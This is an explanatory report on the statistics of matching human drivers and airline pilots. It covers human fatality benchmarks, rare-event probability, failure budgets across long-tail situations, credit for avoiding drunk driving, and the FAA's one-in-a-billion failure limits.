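# Why autonomous systems must handle rare cases: the arithmetic of matching human drivers and pilots

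## How often human drivers and pilots have fatal accidents

In an autonomous vehicle or aircraft, software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and airliners have long flown much of each trip on autopilot while two pilots watch. The usual safety standard for such machines, called parity in this report, is that they cause no more harm per mile, hour or flight than the people they replace. Fatal accidents are so rare that most drivers never have one, so a machine can run for a very long time before anyone learns whether it meets even this modest-sounding standard.

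Checking parity with human drivers or pilots requires an exposure and a benchmark rate. The exposure is the number of miles, hours or flights over which we count failures. The benchmark rate is the human rate of the same kind of accident per unit of exposure. A machine's operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in technical standards) is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds, or the phases of flight, for which it is approved. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour engineers fit to data by machine learning instead of writing rules, such as the software that detects pedestrians in camera images.

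### The road

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, publishes the main count of road deaths. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for the year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. Only 2014 had a lower rate, at 1.08. The rate was 1.38 in 2021 and 1.19 in 2024, so the human benchmark can change by about a quarter within a few years.

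The death rate appears to have fallen further in the first half of 2026. NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). Part of the improvement is seasonal, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. The size of the improvement also depends on who is counting. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council (2026) put deaths over the same six months at 18,460, about a tenth more, and Carrier Management (2026) gives the matching rate as 1.12. The two organizations count differently, and NHTSA includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, whether or not they were in a vehicle.

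The national figure also averages over large differences between states. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island had only 37 deaths, so its rate varies a lot from year to year (it was 0.68 in 2024), but Massachusetts, with 352 deaths, had a rate of 0.57. A machine that matched the New Mexico rate would be nearly three times as deadly per mile as people driving in Massachusetts. Part of that gap probably reflects roads and speeds more than skill, which is a reason to compare driverless cars with local drivers rather than with the whole country.

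### The airlines

The airline trade association IATA (2026) recorded eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one per 4.8 million flights. The average for 2021–2025 was one per 5.6 million, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

Other counts for the same year are lower. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures, which is about one in nine million. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three. The counts differ because each organisation uses different criteria. ICAO counts only scheduled flights. IATA covers commercial flying more broadly, and half of its eight fatal accidents involved turboprops. Boeing covers only larger jets, and its three exclude Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because the group that sorts accidents by type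 still classified it as "unknown or undetermined". Including it would raise Boeing's count to four, the same as the number of jets in IATA's eight.

None of these counts covers the private and recreational flying in light aircraft that makes up much of general aviation. IATA and ICAO count only aircraft above 5,700 kilograms, and Boeing counts only those above about 27,000 kilograms. An airline accident rate is therefore the wrong benchmark for software meant to fly a four-seat aircraft.

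One reason to count flights rather than hours is that the risk per hour varies greatly between phases of flight. Boeing estimates that cruising takes up 57% of a 1.5-hour flight and landing 1%, but over 2016–2025 cruise accounted for 10% of fatal accidents and landing for 35%. Per hour, landing is therefore roughly 200 times as dangerous as cruising, though the ratio is imprecise because the 1% is rounded. An automated system that operates only in cruise must meet a far stricter hourly benchmark than one that also lands the aeroplane, and a single average per flight-hour would hide this difference.

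### Miles, hours and lifetimes

Engineers often work in failures per hour, so death rates per mile need to be converted. For worked examples, it is convenient to round the road rate to 1 death per 100 million miles and assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour. The measured rate for 2025 is a tenth higher. Dividing 100 million miles by 30 miles per hour gives 1 death per 3.3 million hours of driving, or about 3 deaths per 10 million hours.

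According to Boeing, airline jets flew 78.3 million hours over 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 2.4 hours a flight. At that average, IATA's rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is one in roughly 13 million hours. The true number of hours is probably somewhat smaller, because IATA also counts turboprops, which mostly fly shorter trips than the jets in Boeing's data.

Lifetimes are easier to picture than millions of hours. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, equates 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving, or a little under 880,000 miles per lifetime. At the round rate of one death per 100 million miles, there is one death for somewhat more than 110 such lifetimes. Driving 880,000 miles takes nearly 15,000 miles a year for sixty years, so for people who drive less, the number of lifetimes per death is higher.

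| | Road, round figures | Airlines, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | one death | one fatal accident |
| Usual unit | 100 million miles | 5.6 million flights |
| Hours per event | 3.3 million | about 13 million |
| Events per 10 million hours | 3 | about 0.75 |
| Years of non-stop running per event | 380 | about 1,500 |
| Working lives per event | over 110 driving lifetimes | about 660 careers of 20,000 hours |

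(The 20,000-hour career is another round number, chosen for the example.)

The table's road and airline figures can't be compared directly, because the road column counts deaths and the airline column counts accidents, and one airline accident can kill hundreds of people. The fourfold difference between them therefore doesn't show how much safer an hour in an airliner is than an hour in a car. IATA's five-year average is 198 deaths on board a year over 34.5 million flights. At 2.4 hours a flight, that is about 2.4 deaths per million hours that an aircraft flies, eight times the 0.3 per million hours that a car drives. But an airliner carries about 130 passengers, going by ICAO's totals for 2025, so the rate per person on board is about 0.02 deaths per million hours. The rate per person in a car would be higher even with all five seats full.

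Fatal accidents and deaths can also move in opposite directions, so whether flying appears to have become safer can depend on which is counted. By ICAO's count, fatal airline accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Road crash rates are also easy to misread because they can count either crashes or the vehicles involved. According to Waymo's safety data page, the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

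A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile, because one crash can involve two vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, or one per 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and then hits a vehicle outside its fleet, its operator records one crash per 100 miles. The car has done as well as each of the two people, but comparing its rate with the 0.5 makes it look twice as dangerous. This mistake is easy to make because statistical agencies usually publish the number of crashes.

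The same ambiguity affects the round death rate. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths because one crash can kill several people. A crash can also involve several vehicles, so a given vehicle is in a fatal crash more often than the number of crashes suggests. Crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average. The average for fatal crashes may well be different, but if it were the same, one fatal crash per 100 million miles would mean that a given vehicle is in one every 56 million miles.

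Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem, because the rate falls as a driverless fleet grows, even if each car remains just as likely to crash. Nearly all of a small fleet's crashes are with road users outside the fleet. As the fleet grows, more of its crashes are between two of its own cars, so the same number of injuries is divided by the miles of two fleet cars instead of one.

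Miles per crash is a worse unit for comparisons than crashes per mile, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Waymo gives the example of a system that goes 1 million miles per crash where the benchmark is 750,000, and another that goes 500,000 where the benchmark is 250,000. Each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

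### Crashes that never reach the police

Drivers do not report every crash. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes never get into police records. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives the missing share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same NHTSA study for both.

If 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, or about one and a half times as many. For property-damage crashes, the multiplier is 2.5 using the lower estimate of the missing share and 3.3 using the higher one, so the human benchmark for minor crashes is uncertain by about a third. Reporting habits may also differ from place to place, which a national correction would not account for.

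Driverless operators in the United States follow a much stricter rule. They must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Hardly any human drivers would report such a collision to the police. Comparing every reported driverless contact with police records of human crashes therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are, though too large a correction would have the opposite effect.

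Very few deaths go unrecorded, which is a strong argument for using them as the benchmark, but the drawback is that they are rare.

### What to expect when events are rare

The expected count, usually written *m*, is the rate multiplied by the exposure. At 1 death per 100 million miles, *m* is 1 for 100 million miles of driving and 3 for 300 million. The actual number of deaths varies around *m* and can easily be zero.

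The chance of seeing zero has a simple formula. Cut the exposure into a large number *n* of equal pieces, so small that each has a chance of *m/n* of containing an event. The chance that a piece contains none is 1 − *m/n*, and the chance that all of them contain none is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

(1 − *m/n*)ⁿ → e^(−*m*) as *n* grows,

where e is about 2.718. For *m* = 1 the answer is 0.37. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would thus have a better than one in three chance of covering 100 million miles without killing anybody. For *m* = 3 it is 0.05, so the same cars would get through 300 million miles without a death about one time in twenty.

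The derivation assumes that the rate stays constant and that one event does not make another more likely. This is a decent approximation for crashes among millions of separate human drivers, but it is less accurate for a fleet whose cars all run the same software and so have the same faults.

A lifetime without a fatal crash is only weak evidence that a driver is safe. Over a lifetime of 880,000 miles *m* is 0.0088, so more than 99% of drivers will finish without a death, and a driver five times as dangerous as the average would still have about a 96% chance of doing so. Waymo's first results from Atlanta, which cover 5.4 million driverless miles, have a similar limitation. The company says a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance there, and its cars had none. Since e^(−1.2) is 0.30, cars only as safe as a typical driver would also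 have had none about 30% of the time. The company's claim of statistical significance in Atlanta is based on crashes that set off an airbag or caused any injury, which are much more common.

Similar caution applies to the airline figures. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with a five-year average of six. If six is the true long-run average, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one year out of four.

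## How a parity target becomes a limit on failures in rare situations

A death rate per mile is an average over all miles, and on most of them nothing happens that could kill anyone. Most of the risk comes from situations such as a child running out between parked cars, a mattress on the motorway or a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. Parity therefore sets a calculable limit on how often a machine can fail in them.

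### The failure budget

For each kind of situation, three numbers determine how many people the machine kills:

- *r* is how often the situation arises per mile.
- *p* is the chance that the system fails in it.
- *s* is the chance that the failure kills someone. (Strictly, it is the average number of deaths per failure, since one crash can kill several people.)

Multiplying them gives the deaths per mile from that kind of situation, and adding up all the kinds gives the machine's total death rate. Under parity this total can be no higher than the human benchmark rate, *H*:

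*r*₁*p*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*p*₂*s*₂ + … ≤ *H*

*H* is the failure budget shared by all the ways of failing. The formula concerns averages, so it holds even if failures come in clusters. Each death must belong to only one kind of situation, or the sum would count some deaths twice.

Suppose *H* is 1 death per 100 million miles, a round figure, and a certain situation arises once per million miles. Suppose also that one in ten failures in that situation causes a death. If the machine caused no other deaths, *p* could be as high as 10%. The machine would then fail once every 10 million miles and cause one death every 100 million.

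That limit is lenient because it assumes the machine can fail in only one kind of situation, and every machine can fail in more than one. If 100 such kinds of situation share the budget equally, each gets one death per 10 billion miles, and *p* can be at most 0.1%. The machine must then get through each situation at least 999 times out of 1,000. A person who drives 880,000 miles in a lifetime will meet a given one of these situations about once on average, and about four in ten such drivers will never meet it.

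| Kinds of situation, each arising once per million miles | Miles between situations of any of these kinds | Highest *p* that parity allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

Common situations have even stricter limits. Suppose a car has to brake for a slower vehicle once a mile, and one failure in 100 is fatal. Even if this situation accounted for every death the target allows, the car could fail only once in a million times. But a test fleet meets a million such situations in a million miles, so engineers can measure *p* and improve it. In the same distance, the fleet would meet a situation that arises once per million miles only about once, which is too rarely for engineers to do the same.

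Engineers already use calculations like this. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) starts from Swedish data on injured pedestrians and sets a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity. Dividing the average time between encounters with pedestrians by that minimum gives the highest acceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian per encounter. This is the formula above for a single kind of situation, with hours instead of miles. A full budget needs a separate limit for each severity, since a machine could match human drivers on deaths while injuring more people. Aviation also has numerical targets for serious failures.

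*r* may be the hardest number to estimate, because it depends partly on how the machine drives. A car that keeps a longer gap will have to brake hard less often. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this problem about an earlier study, which estimated how often situations arise by having experienced human drivers follow a prescribed route. Developers can also bring *r* for snowy roads close to zero by excluding snow from the operating domain, though the human benchmark should then exclude snow too.

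### Why 99.99% of miles is far from parity

A system that drives 99.99% of miles without a failure fails once every 10,000 miles. If one failure in ten kills someone, the system causes a death every 100,000 miles, which is 1,000 times the human rate. With the same *s*, parity would require driving 99.99999% of miles without a failure, or one failure every 10 million miles.

The hundred kinds of situation in the example above together arise once every 10,000 miles. A car that failed every time one arose but drove perfectly otherwise would therefore also work on 99.99% of miles. The percentage reflects how rare the difficult situations are much more than how well the car handles them.

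Such a car would also seem reliable. It would have a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration ride without a failure, and someone driving it 15,000 miles a year would see a failure about once every eight months.

The figure could still be compatible with parity if nearly all the failures were harmless, such as stopping for a plastic bag, and at most one in 10,000 was fatal. A percentage of trouble-free miles is not evidence of parity without an estimate of *s*.

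### The long tail

So far we have assumed that engineers could write down a fixed list of situations and work through it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that the list may be far too long for that. He calls this obstacle the "heavy tail safety ceiling". The heavy tail, or long tail, is the very large number of situations that are each improbable but together common.

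In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. One car has 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The other car has 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, its engineers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

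The contrast is already large after 100 million miles, even if the longer list has only 10,000 kinds, each arising once per 10 billion miles. As the previous section showed, the chance of not seeing an event is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected count. Each of the 100 kinds has an *m* of 1, and each of the 10,000 kinds has an *m* of 0.01, so 37% of the shorter list and 99% of the longer list have not yet appeared. Since all the kinds on a list are equally common, if engineers fix each kind as soon as it appears, the same percentages of the original hazard remain.

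| | 100 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind arises | once per 100 million miles | once per 10 billion miles |
| Miles between hazards at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds found and fixed in 100 million miles | about 63 | about 100 |
| Hazard remaining | 37% | 99% |
| Miles between hazards afterwards | 2.7 million | 1.01 million |
| Miles of testing until a tenth of the hazard remains | 230 million | 23 billion |

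The last row gives the distance to parity if the car fails in every situation its engineers have not fixed and one failure in ten is fatal. Such a car starts with a death every 10 million miles, ten times the human rate, so its hazard has to fall by nine tenths. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would cover 230 million miles in under a year, but would need 87 years to cover 23 billion.

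The engineers with the longer list of faults fix more of them but reduce the failure rate by less. One sign of this would be that almost every surprise is of a kind they haven't seen before, and surprises do not become less frequent.

#### What the calculation assumes

Bishop and Bloomfield made the same calculation for software in general in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives a period of use *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), so on average it adds λe^(−λ*t*) to the failure rate afterwards. Faults that cause frequent failures add little because testing has probably exposed them, and very rare faults add little because they seldom cause a failure. A fault adds the most, 1/(e*t*), when λ equals 1/*t*. A program that began with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*).

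For 100 kinds and 100 million miles, this upper limit is 0.37 failures per million miles, which matches the 37% in the table. For 10,000 kinds it is 37 per million miles, which offers no assurance because the car's rate was only one per million before testing began. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that testing and correction would not change the failure rate of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults.

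Both examples simplify reality by giving every kind the same frequency. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, which can spread them over several orders of magnitude. If driving hazards are similar, testing soon removes some of a car's problems but rarely reveals others. If, for instance, every tenfold range of frequency contains the same number of kinds, the remaining failure rate is proportional to 1/*t*, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many total miles.

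The calculation also assumes that engineers notice every failure and fix it correctly the first time. If each successful fix takes ten failures, 90% of the hazard remains after 100 million miles, even with only 100 kinds. This is a realistic worry for learned components. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a system on a situation it handled badly may not work. He cites press reports of a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that the problem is worse when a single learned model handles everything from camera image to steering, but says the cause is still unknown.

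#### How long the tail is

Nobody has counted the kinds of dangerous situation on the road. Koopman's 2018 slide describing the real world as heavy-tailed had a question mark in its title. He argues that the list is long because many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and a car should stop, then go when the way is clear. But if the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person may be a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car's training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include enough examples of this difference. Just 20 features that can each be present or absent make over a million different scenes.

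The number of kinds of situation also depends on the system. If one fix teaches a car to handle every object that falls from a lorry, then mattresses, ladders and refrigerators count as one kind, but they count as three if the car has to learn about each separately. A system that generalises well therefore has fewer kinds to learn, even on the same roads.

The long tail is therefore an argument against one way of developing driverless cars more than against the cars themselves. Koopman's position paper, as summarised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never achieve acceptable safety. The car would also have to handle unfamiliar situations and detect surprises so that it can respond cautiously.

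The first of these lowers *p* for situations that nobody has seen, and the second lowers *s*, for example by letting the car make a safe stop. If 10,000 kinds of situation together arise once per million miles, and one failure in ten is fatal, parity requires an average *p* of at most 10%, the same limit as for a single kind that arises that often. But the longer list changes how a developer can meet the limit, because the car has to succeed nine times out of ten in situations it has had no specific practice with, where learned components tend to do badly.

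According to Koopman, human drivers also eventually meet situations they have never encountered, and they get through them partly by noticing that something feels wrong and slowing down to think. The human benchmark includes the times this fails.

### Why parity does not require perfection

Parity limits total failures across all situations and sets no separate limit for any one of them, so it doesn't require an autonomous system to handle rare cases "without failure", as people sometimes say. In the example with 100 kinds of situation, a machine that failed 0.05% of the time in 99 of them would use only half the budget. It could then fail 5% of the time in the hundredth, fifty times the equal share.

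Some situations are so rare that a developer can ignore them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers trees that fall onto German motorways. Assuming one reported case in ten years, it estimates that an automated car would meet this hazard about 6 times per billion hours. It accepts this as part of the remaining risk, without any countermeasure. At the round rate of 3 deaths per 10 million hours, the hazard would use 2% of the budget even if every encounter killed someone. The share would be higher on a motorway with a lower death rate, but a developer could still reasonably work on other hazards instead.

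Vehicles intruding into the car's lane are a much more common hazard. If the car never reacted to them, the estimated risk under the same framework would be 2 per thousand hours, which is far too high to ignore. A developer can justify ignoring a situation only when *r* × *s* is tiny compared with *H*, and only a limited number of times, because fifty hazards like the falling trees would use up the round budget.

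Zero failures would be impossible in any case. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models accidents as the result of a hazard on the road combined with a car that fails to perceive it or respond properly. In the model, some hazards still lead to an accident when the car detects them, for example when another vehicle cuts in too closely. A hazard that the car misses can also pass without an accident, which is one reason why *s* is below 100%.

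Koopman is pessimistic about rare situations, but he agrees that perfection is the wrong test. In his words, ["the safety question was never about catching them all"]. He asks whether developers can catch enough of them that people will accept the risk from the rest. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from this, if they can get there at all.

### Credit for drunk, speeding and distracted driving

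The benchmark rate includes deaths from human failings that a machine can avoid. A computer does not get drunk or distracted by a phone, and its makers can program it to obey speed limits. If it avoids those deaths and otherwise drives as well as people do, it can cause some deaths through failures of its own and still meet the parity target.

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives the latest detailed figures. Of the 39,254 deaths that year, 11,904 (30%) were in crashes with a driver over the alcohol limit, 11,288 (29%) were in speeding-related crashes, and 3,208 (8%) were in crashes with a distracted driver. These add up to 67%, but that total counts some deaths more than once because many drunk drivers also speed.

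NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) reports that 3,880 of the 10,446 speeding drivers in fatal crashes, or 37%, were also over the alcohol limit. If the same share applies to deaths, about 4,200 of the speeding-related deaths are also in the alcohol figure, and the two causes together cover about 19,000 deaths, or 48%. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, since one driver in a crash can be drunk and another speeding. Including distraction would put the total between 48%, if it always coincided with alcohol or speeding, and 57%, if it never did.

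Roughly half of road deaths therefore involve at least one of the three. With *H* at 1 death per 100 million miles, a machine that avoided all of those deaths and matched human drivers in everything else could cause about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles through new kinds of failure and still match the human rate. If these failures occurred in the 100 rare situations of the earlier example, *p* could be 0.05% in each. That is half the earlier figure of 0.1%, which assumed no deaths from ordinary crashes.

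But this credit assumes that machines replace all drivers. A drunk driver can still hit a single driverless car among human drivers. The car's credit depends on how often the driver it replaces would have been the drunk or speeding one. Of the 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 11,367 were over the alcohol limit and 10,446 were speeding. Counting the 3,880 who were both only once gives 17,933 drivers, or 32%. NHTSA's figures for cars and light trucks alone also give 32%, so motorcyclists and lorry drivers are not distorting the result.

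For an early driverless car, the credit is therefore closer to a third of the benchmark than to a half. Including distraction would increase it, though probably not by much. With a credit of a third, *p* in the 100 rare situations could be about 0.03%.

Both fractions are probably too generous. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) stresses that its figures count crashes involving a drunk driver, whether or not alcohol caused them. Some of those crashes would have happened with a sober driver. The machine also has to drive the trips that drunk, speeding and distracted people would have made, and each trip carries some risk. Both fractions also rest on the assumption that the machine matches people in ordinary driving, which its developer has to demonstrate.

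### When a machine does not earn the credit

The machine gets no credit for avoiding bad driving if the benchmark already excludes it. Suppose a regulator compares the machine with sober, attentive drivers who keep to the speed limit, and their crash rate is half the average. If the machine only matches these drivers in ordinary traffic, it is already at the lower limit, and any new kind of failure would put it over. It could be worse than them in some situations only if it were better than them at ordinary driving, perhaps by reacting faster.

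A similar correction applies to the vehicle. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the average human rate includes old cars without the latest safety features as well as drunk drivers. Some of a new driverless car's advantage over that average comes from its being new, and a person driving an equally new car would share it.

The size of the credit also varies with where and when the machine drives. Crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for 40% of road deaths in Texas in 2024 but 23% in Georgia. Nationally, 31% of drivers in fatal crashes at night were over the alcohol limit, compared with 10% by day. A delivery service that runs only in daylight can therefore claim much less credit for sobriety than a taxi service that takes people home from bars, although a national average would give both the same credit.

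A harder objection is that the credit can move harm from one group of people to another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test, partly because a technology can reduce total risk while transferring some of it. Koopman (2024) separately lists avoiding negligent driving as a safety requirement. Under that requirement, avoiding the crashes that drunk drivers cause would not make a car that runs red lights acceptable.

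Machines could meet parity and still transfer many deaths to people outside their vehicles. NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths in crashes with a drunk driver in 2024. Of those killed, 7,247 (61%) were the drunk drivers, 1,483 (12%) were their passengers, and 3,174 (27%) were in other vehicles or outside any vehicle, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If machines prevented all these deaths but caused 11,904 others through their own failures, the total would be unchanged and they would meet parity. But if half of the new victims were outside the machines' vehicles, the machines would kill 5,952 such people, nearly twice the 3,174 who died outside the drunk drivers' vehicles.

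## What changes when the standard is an airline pilot

Aviation engineers were dividing an allowable failure rate among different kinds of failure decades before anyone built a driverless taxi. Their best-known limit allows each kind of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems once per billion flight hours. In the analysis behind that limit, engineers assume that competent pilots are on board to deal with much of what goes wrong, so it isn't the reliability a machine would need to replace a pilot, although people sometimes quote it that way.

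### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit goes back to the safety standard that British regulators applied to Concorde in the 1960s. An appendix to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for manufacturers, sets out the reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. The regulators roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the aircraft's design and systems. A new aircraft's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
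3. Adding up every possible hazard to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

An older European guidance document, *AMJ 25.1309*, uses the same two estimates, and the FAA has matched its terms to the current European version, AMC 25.1309. The third step is the same equal split as in the earlier example of 100 rare driving situations, but with hours instead of miles. Nobody had counted the failures to get the figure of 100.

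The FAA classifies a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people or prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate, to an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work, or much smaller safety margins | 1 per 100,000 |
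| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the crew may not cope | 1 per 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion |

Catastrophic failures also have to satisfy a second rule: no single failure may cause one, however reliable the part (the exceptions are narrow).

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying, so engineers calculate these rates instead of observing them. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once per million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed without anyone noticing. The aircraft therefore loses both once per billion hours. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA expects manufacturers to check that they are.

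### What the limit leaves out

The FAA states that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and they could not be. At 78.3 million flight hours a year, the 2025 figure for airline jets, a failure exactly at the limit would happen about once in 13 years, but a hundred different failures at the limit would together cause about eight catastrophes a year, more than IATA's average of six fatal accidents a year from all causes. Real aircraft must therefore have fewer than a hundred such failures, or failures that are rarer than the limit. The FAA has kept the 1960s figures because aircraft designed to them, along with its other rules, have had an acceptable record.

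The limit also leaves out some hazards that the FAA covers with separate rules, such as an engine that bursts and throws out fragments.

Software needs different treatment from hardware because it does not wear out. A design error is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the circumstances trigger it. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on what it calls development assurance. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and then checks that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this process has to be. An engineer can calculate how often a flight computer's hardware will fail, but the case for its software depends on how carefully people developed it. This process suits a learned component badly because nobody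 wrote down its behaviour as requirements.

For anyone who wants to remove the pilots, the most important omission is pilot error. A manufacturer may count on the crew to correct a failure if doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength. It must verify that the crew will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to act in time. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis assumes that the crew's action always succeeds.

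A failure expected only to add to the crew's workload can therefore count as "major", with a limit of one per 100,000 hours. On an aircraft with no crew and no system to do the crew's job, the same failure might count as "catastrophic". Its limit would then be 10,000 times stricter, and the design could not allow any single fault to cause it.

### The failures that pilots put right

Accident investigators have implicated human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, but this doesn't show that flying would be safer without pilots, because accident records leave out nearly all the cases pilots handled correctly. Uber overlooked this in its 2016 plan for air taxis when it cited pilot error as a leading cause of fatal crashes and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

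*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by NASA psychologist Jon Holbrook, estimates how many times pilots manage an aircraft malfunction for each accident involving human error. Airlines made 244 million jet departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. Holbrook then used an estimate that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or 48.8 million flights. By these estimates, pilots managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error. The same ratio appears in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from ALPA, the largest American pilots' union. If human error played a part in 70% of accidents instead of 80%, the ratio would be about 180,000 to one.

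The 20% comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, and one of its three chairs represented the pilots' union. It studied accidents, incidents, interviews and records from trained observers who watch crews on ordinary flights. The 20% is based on the observers' records. The group's first finding was that pilots often reduce risks and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation".

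Holbrook called his calculation a thought experiment, and the ratio should be treated as little more than that. The working group defined a malfunction as any equipment that fails to work or works improperly, which includes both an engine fire and a fault that would have done no harm if the crew had ignored it. The ratio also compares pilots' successes with accidents rather than with all their errors, most of which do not end in an accident. The same working group found many errors, such as wrong entries in the flight computer and confusion about what the autopilot was doing. It also found that pilots sometimes trust automation too much and are reluctant to step in. A fair comparison would count all the problems pilots solve and all the problems they create, but nobody has collected that data.

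The ratio also leaves out some of what pilots contribute, because it counts only equipment malfunctions. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, interviewed 21 airline pilots about unexpected events on routine flights. Many of the actions they described came before anything went wrong. The pilots anticipated that a published procedure would not work that day, prepared to abandon a landing in case the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway, or listened to other crews on the radio. Some told the aircraft behind them that they had hit a bird, which could help that aircraft but not their own.

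The same researchers looked for such behaviour in flight records. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and used machine learning to find the patterns that usually preceded the excess speed. Some of the other flights showed the same patterns but avoided the excess speed because the pilot had changed the speed setting or slowed the descent. An automated system without this foresight would meet more emergencies than human crews do. In the failure budget, its *r* would be higher as well as its *p*.

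*The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) concludes that removing pilots before understanding what they contribute introduces unknown risks. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than saying that pilots are safer than machines. Neither the 80% nor the 157,000 figure shows how many of the malfunctions a computer could have handled.

### How reliable a replacement would have to be

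In the failure budget formula, *r* is 0.2 malfunctions per flight and *H* is IATA's one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which gives 1.12 million malfunctions for every fatal accident of any kind. If every malfunction that the automation failed to resolve destroyed the aircraft, matching that accident rate would require it to fail no more than once in 1.12 million malfunctions, a success rate of 99.9999%.

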